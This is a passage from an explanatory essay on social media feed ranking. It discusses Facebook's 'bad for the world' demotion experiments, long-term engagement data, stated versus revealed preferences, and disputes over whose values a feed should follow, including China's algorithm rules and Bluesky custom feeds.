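Facebook also asked people whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that people were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had a very large audience. A team trained software to predict which posts would be rated this way and moved them down the feed. People saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often, which "motivated us to try a different approach", according to an internal summary. The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly.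 It left more objectionable material in the feed than the first, but it did not reduce use and was approved.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changes its feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. Under that standard, the company could still use time spent to choose between two versions that both have some benefit, which is what the internal summary describes.

Answering the question comes close to making a moral judgement, but about a post's effect on the world, not the author's reasons for posting. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation, so its moral content may not have been the reason. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a more controversial change.

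### Do the losses last?

Facebook rejected the stronger version after seeing people open the app less often, but an early drop in use doesn't always last. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases that were tracked for longer.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
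| Facebook removed some quality checks for a test group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook tried a partly chronological feed | Time down 3% after ten days in a 2018 test | Time down 20% on average over three months in a 2020 test |
| Twitter kept a test group on a chronological feed from 2016 | – | About 38% fewer posts viewed per day |

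In the first two cases, a short test would have led the company to the wrong decision even commercially, because clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements raise activity for a while and then drive people away. The loss from chronological feeds, however, lasted for months or years. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues also found that people engaged more after moving from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

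These cases show that removing low-quality content can benefit platforms in the long run, but they don't show the same for promoting kindness or calmer politics. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey-based predictions was associated with higher long-term user retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. We also can't tell whether the stronger version of Facebook's "bad for the world" test would have recovered, because the team moved on to a weaker one.

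A company that improves its feed alone may lose users to rivals before it sees any benefit. In the 2020 experiment, people with chronological feeds spent some of the time they saved on TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. If every platform made the same change, people would have fewer places to find the old kind of feed.

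Retention is a better proxy than clicks, since people who come back presumably get something out of a visit. But they may also return because all their friends are there, and retention doesn't measure how the feed affects anyone outside the audience.

### Do people mean what they say?

One objection to surveys and sliders is that people describe the person they would like to be. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted good information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each put together a news feed for an invented person. They chose posts that were more reliable than those in an engagement-maximising feed, and found the result more satisfying.

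However, they also included posts that the invented person would find entertaining or relevant, which suggests that stated preferences can be more realistic than the objection assumes. But the researchers deliberately left out people whose behaviour matched their words, and choosing a feed for someone else is easier than having to use it yourself.

Add News gives the objection some support. It supplied the credible, varied news that people often say they want, but participants reported worse experiences and knew no more about the news afterwards. The researchers chose the sources, so participants might have been happier with their own choices. Still, a platform should check whether people are glad of a feed after a few months, rather than rely only on what they asked for at the start.

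The other worry is that people will ask for an echo chamber. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences mostly hid posts by the reader's opponents, and sliders could have a similar effect. In the experiment with all 19 sliders, people's settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their own values. Someone who turns tradition up and tolerance down may see fewer posts by people who disagree.

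Bridging avoids this by requiring approval from both sides, but it could bury a minority view that deserves a hearing. Gentlemen who fought duels were unlikely to approve when British newspapers mocked duelling, so a feed that required their approval would have delayed the change in custom that Westra describes. Personal preferences and bridging have opposite weaknesses, so a feed that combined them would probably be safer than one that relied on either alone.

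### Who chooses the values?

The harder objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as constructive, hostile or good. Piccardi's software, for example, treated opposition to bipartisan cooperation as one sign of a harmful post, though people may have good reasons to oppose a particular compromise. Engagement-based ranking doesn't avoid this problem, since people at the company still choose the weights, but openly moral aims invite disputes over whose morals the feed should follow.

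Facebook had software to detect "hate bait", posts that provoke hateful comments without breaking the rules. According to Roose and colleagues, the company limited it to groups after its policy team found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, denied a political motive and said that publishers could suffer unfairly for their followers' comments. Whatever the motive, a standard that doesn't mention politics can affect one party far more than another, and its designers then have to decide whether that is a flaw.

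China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", officials' term for uplifting material in line with the Communist Party's message. Companies must put approved material in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. They can still rank by engagement, but the state's priorities come first.

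The same rules contain protections that many critics of Western platforms would welcome. They forbid algorithms that addict users and require companies to let people switch off personalised recommendations. So a government can protect users from a company's aims while imposing its own aims on them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use their method to force values on a population. Their formula would still work if an official fixed everyone's slider for obedience at 1.

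This is a strong argument against letting one authority set everyone's values, but it gives little reason to keep ranking by engagement. A company that ranks by replies also imposes a priority on its users, usually without telling them. The danger is greatest when people can't see the weights, change them or switch platforms, and a hidden engagement formula on a dominant platform has some of the same faults.

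User-chosen feeds let more people decide what a feed shows. On Bluesky, people can subscribe to feeds that other users have made, or build their own with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. They can choose a feed with no politics or one with only angry political posts. A government or company then has less power over what everyone sees, although the makers of popular feeds gain some.

Most people never use ranking controls, though. On most platforms at the workshop, no more than a few per cent of users touched any control besides following accounts. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Whoever sets the default therefore still decides for many people. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold, which suggests that poor design is part of the reason people don't use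 them.

Letting people choose their feed also protects only the person who chooses. A viewer who objects to the video of Maree and her bouquet can pick a feed that leaves such videos out, but the video stays in other people's feeds, and Maree can't change that through her own settings.
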